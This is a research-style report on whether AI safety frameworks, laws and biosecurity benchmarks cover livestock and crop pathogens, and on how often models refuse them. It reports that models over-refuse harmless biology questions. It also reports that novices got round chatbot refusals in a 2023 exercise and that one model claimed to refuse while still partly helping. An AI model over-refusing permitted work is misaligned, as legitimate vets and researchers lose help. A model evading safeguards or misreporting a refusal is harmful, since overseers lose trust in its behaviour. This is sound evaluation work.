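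The thresholds are this high partly because a framework can commit a company to drastic steps. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches a High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and to halt further development at the Critical biological threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. If a billion dollars of farm losses were enough to trigger these steps, a company would have to take them far more often. OpenAI says its protections also address many harms below the severe-harm figures.

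### The Biological Weapons Convention

A state can break the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention without causing any damage. Article I forbids member states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It also forbids weapons and equipment designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes.

Article I doesn't list the possible victims, but the member states have repeatedly affirmed at their review conferences that the treaty covers agents that affect humans, animals or plants. A state that prepared foot-and-mouth disease virus or wheat rust for an attack would clearly violate it, though the treaty allows a laboratory to keep the same organisms to test vaccines or resistant crops, because that purpose is peaceful.

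The treaty imposes no duty on AI developers, but it requires governments to prohibit the same conduct within their own territory, which they usually do through criminal law. The United States did so with a statute that defines a biological agent as one that can cause disease in "a human, an animal, a plant, or another living organism". Of these texts, the statute most clearly includes agricultural pathogens, and it long predates chatbots. But it punishes people who make or use weapons and does not require a company to train its model to refuse.

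### AI laws in California, New York and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. For a biological harm to count, the model must have given expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon.

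SB 53 does not mention animals or plants, but livestock and standing crops are property, so farm losses can count. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form. This exception would cover a good deal of ordinary veterinary and agricultural advice.

OpenAI wrote a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet this law and the European code. It adopts the figures of "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages or losses" from a single incident. The economic threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is at least a hundred times higher than the legal one. OpenAI explains that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently because it expresses the company's own approach to the most serious dangers. Anthropic similarly uses the plain meaning of "catastrophic" in its Responsible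 Scaling Policy and deals with SB 53's figures in separate compliance documents.

The two OpenAI documents differ less in practice than in their financial figures, because the upper two biological risk tiers in the legal document repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. The lower financial figure therefore widens the range of harms that OpenAI considers without adding a new biological test. The tiers do not mention livestock or crop disease.

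New York's RAISE Act is similar. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to rights in money or property. A biological case had to involve creating or using a weapon, but the harm did not have to come from a single incident. The wording was potentially broader than California's, since "rights in money" might have covered some purely financial losses as well as dead animals. Later amendments brought the act much closer to SB 53.

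The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, by contrast, treats CBRN risks as systemic without requiring a minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's summary for the code describes the category as the risk of enabling "attacks or accidents", for example by making it much easier for malicious people to acquire or release "related weapons or materials". This wording includes accidents and materials, so it does not depend on whether a cattle virus counts as a weapon.

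The code also comes closer than the American laws to naming animals. Its examples of wider risks that developers should consider include risks to the environment, economic security and non-human welfare. Non-human welfare includes that of animals, though the phrase concerns their suffering more than the spread of disease between farms. Crops would come under economic security, if anywhere.

### A deliberate outbreak on the scale of 2001

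Suppose someone with expert-level help from an AI model deliberately started an outbreak as large as Britain's in 2001. The virus infects nobody, and the costs are the same. The National Audit Office's total of £13.8 billion, in 2023–24 prices, converts to dollars at roughly $1.25 to the pound:

£13.8 billion × 1.25 ≈ $17 billion

This would not count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework. Even if "hundreds of billions" began at $100 billion, it would take about six such outbreaks to reach the threshold. The highest American forecast from PricewaterhouseCoopers, $33.6 billion, is about a third of that. An agricultural attack would have to be several times worse than any livestock outbreak considered so far to qualify on cost alone.

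SB 53 would probably count it, but not simply because $17 billion exceeds $1 billion. Most of the total was lost tourism, and a hotel with empty rooms has lost income without losing property in the ordinary sense. A cautious calculation would include only the payments to farmers, which were mainly compensation for slaughtered animals. At the 2001 exchange rate of about $1.44 to the pound, these come to:

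£1.4 billion × 1.44 ≈ $2 billion

This is still twice the legal threshold. It would be odd to leave out the slaughter, because it is the standard response to foot-and-mouth disease and a predictable result of releasing the virus. A developer's lawyer could still object that officials ordered it and that many of the animals were healthy.

The single-incident condition is easy to meet if one release causes the whole epidemic, even if the virus then spreads to thousands of farms over many months. The condition is harder to meet if the attacker releases the virus in several places at different times, because a court might treat each release as a separate incident, and some of them might cost less than $1 billion. Crop diseases raise a similar problem. A new rust can reduce harvests over several seasons, and the longer the losses continue, the harder it is to trace them all to one event.

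The weapon condition depends on intent. Foot-and-mouth disease virus is research material in a vaccine laboratory, but on any ordinary understanding it is a biological weapon if the person holding it plans to infect a herd. The 2001 outbreak would not meet the condition, because the farmer who started it had no such plan.

| Text | Deaths or injuries | Economic loss | Further condition | Would it count a deliberate outbreak like 2001? |
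|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None for severe harm | No |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | No figure | No figure | Weapon with potential for "catastrophic damages" | Doubtful |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | No figure | No figure | Novel weapon; consequences like those of COVID-19 | No |
| Google DeepMind | No figure | No figure | "Severe harm" | Unclear |
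| Anthropic and OpenAI usage policies | No minimum | No minimum | Weapon | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion of property | Weapon; single incident | Probably |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 | At least $1 billion | Weapon | Yes |
| EU code of practice | No figure | No figure | Systemic risk | Probably |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No minimum | No minimum | Hostile purpose | Yes, if a state prepared it |

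The thresholds with both figures also imply a rough exchange rate between money and casualties. Dividing one figure by the other gives:

California: $1 billion / 50 = $20 million per casualty

New York, as passed: $1 billion / 100 = $10 million per casualty

OpenAI: $100 billion / 1,000 = $100 million per casualty

The OpenAI result uses the lowest plausible reading of both "hundreds of billions" and "thousands". An outbreak costing $17 billion would be as serious as an attack with 850 casualties at California's rate, or 170 at OpenAI's. These ratios are only a guide, because the drafters probably didn't intend to put a price on a life and all three rules count serious injuries with deaths. They do show that OpenAI's framework gives farm losses, relative to casualties, about a fifth of the weight that California's law gives them.

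The choice of ratio would also affect any measurement of a refusal gap. A researcher using California's ratio would match foot-and-mouth disease with a deadlier human pathogen than a researcher using OpenAI's would. The first researcher would expect a model to be stricter about questions on the cattle disease, and could find a gap where the second found none.

### From written policy to refusals

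These documents are evidence of what developers and legislators want to prevent, but much weaker evidence of what a model refuses, because several steps separate a threshold from a model's answer. The developer tests whether a model has a dangerous ability. If it does, the company adds protections, and engineers decide which requests to block. A framework governs when this process begins, but usually leaves the choice of which requests to block to other documents or to unpublished examples.

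A filter can cover far more than the harm that led a company to build it. Anthropic's plan for known weapons includes filters, continual testing by people who try to get round them, and exemptions for trusted users. Suppose the company switched on the filters because a model could help with a human virus. The filters might also block a question about foot-and-mouth disease, which would not have crossed the threshold itself, because the methods for growing and handling viruses overlap a good deal between species.

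The exemptions could matter a great deal to vets and plant scientists. A company that gives them access to an unfiltered or less filtered model can block agricultural requests from the general public without stopping legitimate research. Without such access, the filter would also hold up people whose job is to control the disease. Both points hold whether or not the framework mentions animals.

A broad ban can also be poorly enforced. OpenAI's usage policies clearly forbid making a weapon from a cattle virus, but few people would announce that purpose. They would more likely ask a technical question that a vet might also ask, and the model might answer it. OpenAI has acknowledged a similar gap between its rules and its models' behaviour. In October 2026, it updated its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should act, and said that current models did not yet fully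 follow it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

The lack of any mention of animals and plants is also weak evidence. Anthropic's thresholds don't name any human pathogens either, and that doesn't mean Claude answers every question about smallpox. General wording can cover a wheat fungus as well as a human virus, and is a problem only if the people who write the tests, label the training examples and set the filters all assume that "biological weapon" means something that infects people.

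## What capability tests and red-teaming have covered

Most public tests of AI models' abilities in dangerous biology focus on human diseases. Five well-known tests appeared between 2023 and 2026, and none was about livestock or crop disease. These capability tests measure what a model knows or can do when it cooperates, and developers use the results to decide how strong its safeguards should be. Safeguards against a harm that nobody tests for may therefore be weaker than a company's written rules imply.

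### The 2023 classroom exercise

In 2023, instructors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked students without scientific training to find out whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Three groups of three or four students had one hour with GPT-4 and several other chatbots. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha et al., 2023) reported that the chatbots suggested four viruses: 1918 influenza, a lab-modified bird flu virus, smallpox and Nipah. The chatbots answered most questions freely. Two groups met occasional refusals and got round them, and the third met none.

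Bird flu also infects poultry and Nipah can infect pigs, so both are agricultural pathogens. But the students considered them only as threats to people, and the paper measures harm in deaths. It recommends that developers remove from their training data the publications most relevant to "causing mass death". These might be less than 1 percent of the publications in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and would not include a paper on wheat rust.

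Soice and colleagues called the exercise qualitative and did not keep detailed records or repeat the same prompts. They had no comparison group working without chatbots, so they couldn't measure how much the chatbots helped. Later researchers still focused on novices and dangerous viruses but used better methods.

### Question sets and computer-based tasks

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark contains 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They cover knowledge that is close to dangerous information but not dangerous itself. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote that the biology questions focus mainly on "transmissible potential pandemic agents" such as influenza and smallpox, with some material on anthrax. They chose this focus because they thought most of the emerging risk came from advances in synthetic biology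 that make transmissible agents easier to obtain or modify.

That reason would also apply to foot-and-mouth disease virus, which spreads very easily between animals. It explains why WMDP puts contagious agents ahead of anthrax, but not why those agents should be human pathogens. To justify that choice, Li and colleagues would have to add a judgement about how much worse a human epidemic would be.

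WMDP's focus matters because it is also used to guide unlearning, which is further training that removes selected knowledge from a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that one such method lowered models' WMDP scores while largely preserving their general abilities. A model trained this way might lose some knowledge relevant to livestock viruses, because laboratory methods overlap, but it would probably keep most of what it knew about crop fungi. Refusals or filters would then be the only safeguard for crops, while unlearning would add some protection against misuse of human viruses.

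The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) checks whether a model can work out what has gone wrong in a virology experiment. Each question has several statements, and the model must pick out all the correct ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on questions within their own specialities. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found the VCT still useful, whereas models had come close to the maximum score on two other benchmarks it compared. The VCT covers virology in general, so some questions may involve animal viruses, but a single overall score would not show how a model did on them. Because the test is limited to virology, it excludes fungal diseases such as wheat rust.

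Zhang and colleagues gave novices VCT questions and seven other sets of biology tasks, some with AI models to help and some with only the internet. On VCT, novices scored 27.7 percent with the models and 5.1 percent without. Experts, who had no AI help, scored 22.2 percent. On another set, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers practical work with organisms that infect people, novices scored 41.3 percent with AI help and 10.4 percent without. None of the eight sets is an equivalent test for animal or plant pathogens.

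*ABC-Bench* tests AI agents on three computer-based biology tasks: designing pieces of DNA that fit together, writing code for a laboratory robot, and getting a DNA order past the checks that suppliers use to catch dangerous sequences. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) found that every model they could score did better than the median human expert. The experts' scores may understate their ability, because they had to write code for work they would normally do with specialised design software.

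The skills ABC-Bench tests depend little on which species a pathogen infects, but Liu and colleagues gave human-infecting viruses as their example of what suppliers' checks should catch. Models refused the task involving those checks more often than any other, even though the researchers had worded it to hide its purpose. Three of the eight models refused it on every attempt.

### The novice laboratory trial

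Good answers from an AI model may not help people much with laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five tasks that together imitate the production of a virus from its known genetic sequence. The participants worked with human cells and a harmless virus that is common in gene therapy research.

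Four people with AI models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6 percent), a difference that chance could easily explain. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent, compared with 55.3 percent), but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers combined the tasks and estimated that AI help made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

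The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. So few people finished that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The newest models in it, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from August 2025 and are no longer the best available. Homeland Security Newswire reported that researchers at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio later studied the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. More accurate models might help novices more.

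The models ran without their providers' filters, so the trial provides little evidence about whether safeguards would have stopped anyone. Its results are also more relevant to livestock viruses than to crop fungi. Research on livestock viruses, like research on human ones, involves growing animal cells and assembling DNA, but work on crop fungi requires different skills.

| Test | What it measures | Organisms in view | Harm in view |
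|---|---|---|---|
| MIT classroom exercise, 2023 | Chatbots' help to novices | Four possible pandemic viruses | Mass death |
| WMDP biology questions, 2024 | Knowledge related to weapons | Mainly pandemic agents; some anthrax | Pandemics and other lethal attacks |
| VCT, 2025 | Troubleshooting of experiments | Viruses | Misuse of virology skills |
| ABC-Bench, 2026 | DNA design and laboratory automation | Human-infecting viruses, as an example | Acquisition of dangerous DNA |
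| Novice laboratory trial, 2026 | Hands-on laboratory work | A harmless stand-in virus | Production of a virus by a novice |

These tests are less independent than they appear. SecureBio researchers worked on the first four, and ABC-Bench and the laboratory trial share an author and a funder. The tests' common focus may therefore reflect the priorities of a fairly small group of specialists, and it would be a mistake to count it as five separate judgements that agricultural disease matters less.

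### Developers' system cards

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the safety reports released with new models. The cards often cover the public tests, private tests, and red-teaming, in which people act as malicious users to look for weaknesses.

Anthropic reported more than ten biology and chemistry evaluations for Claude Opus 4. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), longer virology tasks, questions on bioweapons, a trial of whether the model helped people plan to acquire them, and red-teaming by experts from the consultancy Deloitte. In a later model card, Anthropic gave results for ten biological tests, three with virology in their titles. Another card included a trial of whether the model helped people write virology protocols.

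Anthropic's more recent decisions have relied heavily on human judgement. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, found that the company's conclusion about novel weapons depended mostly on red-teaming by experts and non-experts. The testers had found that the model lacked strategic judgement and did not provide expert-level ideas or reliable technical guidance. Relying on testers' judgement makes the choice of testers important, because a virologist may not recognise good advice about a wheat disease or think to ask for it.

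A gap in testing can also carry over when one model is judged by comparison with another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reported tests on chemical and biological weapons and concluded that the model did not go beyond the company's most capable one. This comparison is a reasonable way to judge a weaker model, but it doesn't cover agricultural disease if nobody tested the stronger model on it.

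OpenAI has used a similar range of tests. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's later comparison of developers, lists questions on virology and laboratory troubleshooting, and external tests by SecureBio on virology, human pathogens and molecular biology. The list again includes a test on human pathogens but no agricultural equivalent.

Some of OpenAI's newest tests depend less on the species that a disease infects. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three. In one, the model receives details of 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and must predict which hypotheses the results supported. In another, it must invent methods for problems in computational biology, such as predicting how stable a protein is. The third, from the company Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory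 project the model can do alone, with three harmless organisms as stand-ins. High scores would be relevant to agricultural pathogens as well as human ones, but they would not show whether the model knew enough about a particular crop disease to be dangerous.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) treats CBRN information as one of four areas where severe risk seems most likely. That category is broad enough to include agricultural disease, but this does not establish that anyone tested for it.

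None of the tests named in these accounts has livestock or crop disease in its title or description, and none of the testers is identified as a vet or plant pathologist. A test with a title such as "creative biology" could include an agricultural question, and a team of biologists could include someone who has worked on crops. But a developer that prioritized agriculture would probably have given it a separate test, as several have done for virology.

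### Government testing

The UK government's AI Security Institute wrote Inspect, a software tool for testing AI models. Liu and colleagues used it to run ABC-Bench, and Zhang and colleagues used it to test models on multiple-choice questions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has red-teamed Anthropic's models for biological risks. Neither Inspect nor the title of the red-teaming exercise specifies which organisms to cover.

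A 2024 Department of Homeland Security report to the White House on AI and CBRN risks gives a little more indication of government priorities. Axios' *DHS*, a news summary of the report, mentions agriculture only as something AI could help, by raising crop yields. It also quotes the department's concern about "inconsistent access to relevant CBRN expertise", a problem for any organisation that wants specialists to write tests.

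That year the US standards institute, which now houses CAISI, asked for advice on how to evaluate AI models used in chemistry and biology. In its reply, Center for Health Security (2024) listed abilities that a group of experts considered particularly worrying. One was turning an animal pathogen into a human one, which makes livestock disease relevant as a possible source of human disease. Another was helping a pathogen spread "within or between species". Taken literally, that wording would cover a virus that infects only cattle, so it gave evaluators some reason to include agricultural harm.

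Britain has since set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. One of its two aims is to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention covers weapons against animals and plants, so the lab could include them under that aim.

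Governments keep some of their tests private, partly because a published test could reveal what would help an attacker. Li and colleagues noted in 2024 that government institutions and major developers kept most of their tests private, and they left some areas out of WMDP because a public dataset could not safely include them. Agricultural pathogens have received little attention in public work, but unpublished tests could cover them.

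### Why testers put pandemics first

A disease that spreads between people can kill far more of them than any other biological harm. Soice and colleagues put the death toll from COVID-19 at 20 million or more, and pointed out that a large nuclear explosion in a major city would kill considerably fewer. The exchange rates implied by laws and company policies allow a rough comparison with agriculture. At California's rate, an outbreak like Britain's in 2001 equals about 850 casualties, so:

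20 million / 850 ≈ 23,500

A pandemic on that scale would therefore be as serious as about 23,500 outbreaks of foot-and-mouth disease. At OpenAI's rate, it would be roughly five times higher. Both figures leave out the pandemic's economic cost, which would raise them.

A fair comparison must also allow for the chance that an attack fails. Soice and colleagues thought none of the four viruses in the classroom exercise was especially likely to cause a deliberate pandemic, but they estimated that releasing one would kill a million people on average even if it had only a 5 percent chance of causing a pandemic and was a tenth as deadly as it had been historically. That would equal nearly 1,200 outbreaks on the scale of 2001. Putting agriculture first would make sense only if AI models made an agricultural attack more than a thousand times as likely as an attack on people, and nothing in the record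 of past attacks supports a ratio that high.

Expert time is also scarce. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied automatic marking because evaluations relying on human specialists are often slow and expensive. Human experts spent 175 hours on the ABC-Bench tasks. In the laboratory trial, 153 people attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, a total of more than 22,000 hours. An organisation that can afford only one such trial has good reason to choose the deadliest kind of pathogen.

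This argument is much weaker for question sets, which cost far less. WMDP's 4,157 questions cost more than $200,000, or about $48 each. At that rate, 300 questions on livestock and crop disease would cost around $14,400. Harder questions would cost more, but even ten times that amount would be small compared with the cost of developing a leading AI model. Vets and plant pathologists could write most of the questions, so the work would take little time away from the virologists who work on human disease.

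Developers already have several virology tests, and they would probably learn less from another than they did from the first. A first agricultural test could therefore be more useful than a sixth virology test, even if a pandemic is thousands of times worse than a livestock or crop outbreak, provided that the result might change what a developer does.

### What remains unknown without agricultural tests

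The public tests provide some evidence of how much models help people work with human viruses, but researchers have to guess for livestock and crop diseases. A model might help very little, because veterinary and farming organisations already publish so much about these diseases, or it might help a good deal by explaining specialist research to novices.

Judging how much a missing refusal matters requires measuring uplift, which is how much a model's answer helps an attacker beyond what other sources offer. A test that counts only refusals doesn't measure this. Suppose a model answers a technical question about a cattle virus but refuses a matched question about a human one. The gap is serious if the answer solves a problem that would have stopped an attacker. If the answer adds nothing to what a textbook offers, the gap has little effect on safety, and closing it would mainly inconvenience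 vets.

Refusals are a poor measure of capability. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a benchmark, SPIKE-Bench, where models' refusals did not reliably indicate how hazardous the protein sequences they produced were likely to be. A model that refuses often may still give dangerous help when it does answer, and a more willing model may have little useful to offer.

Refusals also make capability harder to measure. Liu and colleagues left refused attempts out of their scores, while Zhang and colleagues counted them as zero when they ran AI models alone on a long virology task. If a model refuses half of its attempts and gets 90 percent of the rest right, it scores 90 percent when refusals are left out and 45 percent when they count as zero. The higher score is a better guide to what someone could get from the model after defeating its safeguards, and the lower one to what an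 ordinary user would get. An agricultural test would need to report both, because a model that refused fewer questions about crop pathogens than about human ones could appear more capable on crops when refusals count as zero, even if it knew no more about them.

Developers can add safeguards before test results are conclusive. OpenAI applied its stricter biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks, without "definitive evidence" that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. OpenAI could take the same precaution with agricultural pathogens. But the model would then wrongly refuse some legitimate questions from farmers, vets and plant breeders, and without a test OpenAI could not measure the benefit to weigh against those refusals.

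## Refusal rates on direct questions about agricultural pathogens

BioTIER, a refusal benchmark that SecureBio published in July 2026, provides the most direct evidence so far on whether models refuse questions about agricultural pathogens less often than questions about human ones, because two of its categories cover agricultural pathogens. But those categories contain only 20 questions in total, and SecureBio has not published a refusal rate for either.

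### The three sets of prompts

Fifteen specialists wrote BioTIER's 542 prompts by hand. Marshall and colleagues say they all have PhDs and expertise in virology, microbiology, biosecurity or another field of dual-use research. Those from other fields could include vets or plant pathologists, but the paper doesn't mention any. Experts reviewed every prompt in three rounds and kept only the ones they agreed on.

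The prompts come in three sets that differ in how much harm the answers could do. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* recommends who should get answers to each set.

| Set | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The small amount of information most useful for causing mass harm | No general user |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Research knowledge with notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers |
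| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including basic questions on sensitive topics | Everyone |

A chatbot open to the public should therefore refuse 249 + 149 = 398 prompts and answer the other 144.

The prompts vary so that a model cannot do well just by reacting to alarming words or famous names. They range from single sentences to descriptions of a research project several paragraphs long, and some deliberately leave out the pathogen's name. They also cover many kinds of organism, including livestock viruses and crop fungi, to check that models recognise danger beyond a few well-known diseases.

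### How the researchers scored refusals

Marshall and colleagues ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models from 10 developers, collecting more than 280,000 responses. Each attempt was a single message in a new conversation, with no software tools or worked examples. The researchers set the models to reason for as long as was practical.

The researchers recorded a refusal if the provider's system reported blocking an attempt. Otherwise, three smaller AI models acted as judges and voted on whether the response contained the specific information requested. A response that gave the information after a warning counted as an answer, while a long, friendly reply that offered only generalities counted as a refusal. When a response was empty, the judges read the model's written reasoning where available, and the researchers recorded a refusal if that was empty too. The three judges agreed on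 about 96 percent of the responses they read.

A model can decline a request and still help with it, so it is important to judge the substance of the response. In April 2026, SecureBio tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a series of protein design tasks. On one task, the model said in every run that it was refusing, but then suggested alternatives that met part of the request and earned some marks. A test that only searched for phrases such as "I can't help" would have counted every run as a refusal.

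BioTIER's scores do not reflect whether an answer is correct. A confident but wrong reply about a cattle virus counts the same as an accurate one, so the scores set only an upper limit on what a user could learn. Marshall and colleagues also left out longer conversations, languages other than English, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), so a model that refuses a direct question might still answer if the request is disguised.

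Provider filters affect the scores too. OpenAI had switched off its biology filter for the April test, and the early version of GPT-5.5 refused fewer of the dangerous prompts than GPT-5.4 had with its filter on. SecureBio drew no conclusion about how well the new model would be protected after release, because the missing filter might explain the whole difference.

### Results for all dangerous prompts

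Correct refusal rates ranged from 5.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three other Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 4.6, came next, at 94 to 96 percent. Most of OpenAI's full-size reasoning models and xAI's Grok reasoning models scored between 65 and 80 percent. Older, smaller and open-weight models generally scored lower, and the best open-weight model, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, scored 47.1 percent.

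A model's developer is a poor predictor of how the model behaves. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 41.1 percent of the dangerous prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4 only 28.1 percent. Marshall and colleagues attribute these low rates to Anthropic's decision to apply its strongest protections to its most capable models, although the same usage policy covers all of them.

Nearly all the models answered the harmless prompts, most of them more than 98 percent of the time. The exceptions were the models that refused the most dangerous prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3 percent of the harmless prompts and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7 percent. Most of the harmless prompts they didn't answer were basic questions close to a dangerous subject, which suggests that the safeguards are too strict near the boundary rather than blocking biology in general.

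BioTIER provides almost no evidence on how often models refuse farmers, vets and plant breeders, because none of its 24 harmless themes is about livestock or crop disease. The closest theme has six prompts on the basic biology of bacteria, fungi and prions (misfolded proteins that cause diseases such as BSE, or "mad cow disease"). Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly refused three of the six and Claude Opus 4.7 refused four. Six prompts are far too few to estimate a rate, but plant pathologists, who work largely on fungi and bacteria, have some reason to expect these models to refuse harmless questions.

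Stricter models tend to refuse nearly everything that more permissive models refuse, plus some other prompts. In Marshall and colleagues' statistical analysis of refusals, overall strictness accounted for 61 percent of the variation between models. The next largest component, at 10 percent, was linked to whether a prompt was practical or conceptual. They did not report testing whether the host species made a difference. Without further information, the best guess for a model's refusal rate on agricultural prompts is therefore its rate on all dangerous prompts.

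That guess could still be far off, because refusal rates can vary widely by subject. In SecureBio's capability tests, Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the questions on general molecular biology and more than 90 percent of those on human pathogens of special concern. This difference is not a refusal gap, because the pathogen questions are more sensitive.

### Changes within weeks

Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four leading models on 2 July 2026, using the same prompts and scoring. They had first tested Claude Opus 4.8 five weeks earlier and the other three about seven weeks earlier.

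| Model | Dangerous prompts refused in May | Refused on 2 July | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −15 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 0 |

Some of the safeguards around the models changed between May and July, although the model names stayed the same. None of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals came from a provider filter in May, but nearly all of them did in July, so Google had evidently added one. The filter made little difference to harmless questions, and the share of harmless prompts answered changed by no more than about two percentage points for each of the four models.

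These shifts are larger than most refusal gaps researchers hope to detect. Someone who tested Gemini on livestock pathogens in May and on human pathogens in July would probably have found a large gap, even if the model refused both at the same rate on any given day. Researchers therefore have to test both groups of pathogens on the same day, and repeat the test before describing a model's current behaviour.

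SecureBio adds new models to its public dashboard of BioTIER scores as they appear. One model outside the original 52 is GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group of organisations on 26 June. It refused 66 percent of the dangerous prompts and answered 99 percent of the safe ones, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. GPT-5.5 refused at a similar rate in May and a much lower rate in July. The 66 percent is an average over all the dangerous prompts, so the rate for agriculture could be much lower or higher.

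### BioTIER's agricultural prompts

Two of BioTIER's themes are specifically about agriculture. The high-impact theme has 11 prompts, all in the Catastrophe Avoidance set, and the medium-impact theme has 9, all in the dual-use research set. Together they are 5 percent of the 398 dangerous prompts. The high-impact theme covers how the pathogens cause disease, how people grow and modify them, and how the pathogens might overcome crops' resistance genes.

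Livestock and plant pathogens also appear under other themes, such as those on weapons in general or on obtaining a live organism. Marshall and colleagues list how many prompts involve each select agent, and grouping their list by the sections of the US Select Agent list gives these totals:

| Group of prompts | Catastrophe Avoidance | Dual-use research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-impact agricultural theme | 11 | 0 | 11 |
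| The 13 agents in the veterinary section | 19 | 16 | 35 |
| The 6 agents in the plant section | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Total | 31 | 27 | 58 |

The nine medium-impact prompts all involve select agents, so they are presumably among the 47 prompts in the middle two rows. If so, BioTIER has about 58 prompts on agricultural pathogens, or 15 percent of its dangerous prompts. Eight of these are about avian influenza virus, which can also kill people, and without them the total is about 50. Both prompts about foot-and-mouth disease virus are in the Catastrophe Avoidance set, but neither belongs to the high-impact agricultural theme, which has no select agents.

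The names of the two agricultural themes reflect a judgement about severity. Marshall and colleagues sorted information into sets by its impact on biosecurity, its potential for misuse and how much scientists need it, but they published no threshold of losses or deaths that separates high impact from medium. Their ranking differs from the official one, since 11 of the 12 prompts about plant select agents are in the dual-use set, while the high-impact theme, whose pathogens are not select agents, is in the stricter set.

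Which set a prompt belongs to also depends on what it asks. All five prompts about the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus are in the dual-use set, although the original virus killed tens of millions of people. A pathogen's inclusion in the Catastrophe Avoidance set therefore doesn't mean that SecureBio considers it worse than every pathogen in the dual-use set.

Nine of the 11 prompts about the main smallpox virus are in the Catastrophe Avoidance set, compared with 1 of the 12 about plant select agents. A model that followed SecureBio's distinction between the sets would therefore refuse more of the smallpox prompts than the plant prompts, even if the host had no effect on its answers. A fair comparison between crops and people would have to stay within one set, and the dual-use set has only 11 plant prompts.

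### What the published tables imply

SecureBio could calculate a refusal rate for the agricultural themes from its own data, but it has reasons not to publish one. It withholds or anonymises material it considers hazardous. In the BioTIER paper, Marshall and colleagues used codes in place of the names of the themes that the strictest models handled worst, because a list of weak subjects would help an attacker.

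The paper's tables allow two inferences that Marshall and colleagues do not state. The first is that the four strictest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, refused each of the 11 high-impact agricultural prompts in at least seven of ten runs. The second is that nearly all the models share a weakness on one non-agricultural theme. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme, and it accounted for more than two-fifths of the prompts that each of the four strictest models answered when it should have refused.

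These inferences suggest that the best-protected models do not neglect agriculture altogether. A safeguard that covered only human disease would probably have let through at least one of 11 direct requests about the most serious farm pathogens. The tables do not establish how the four models handled the nine medium-impact prompts, or how the other 48 models handled either theme.

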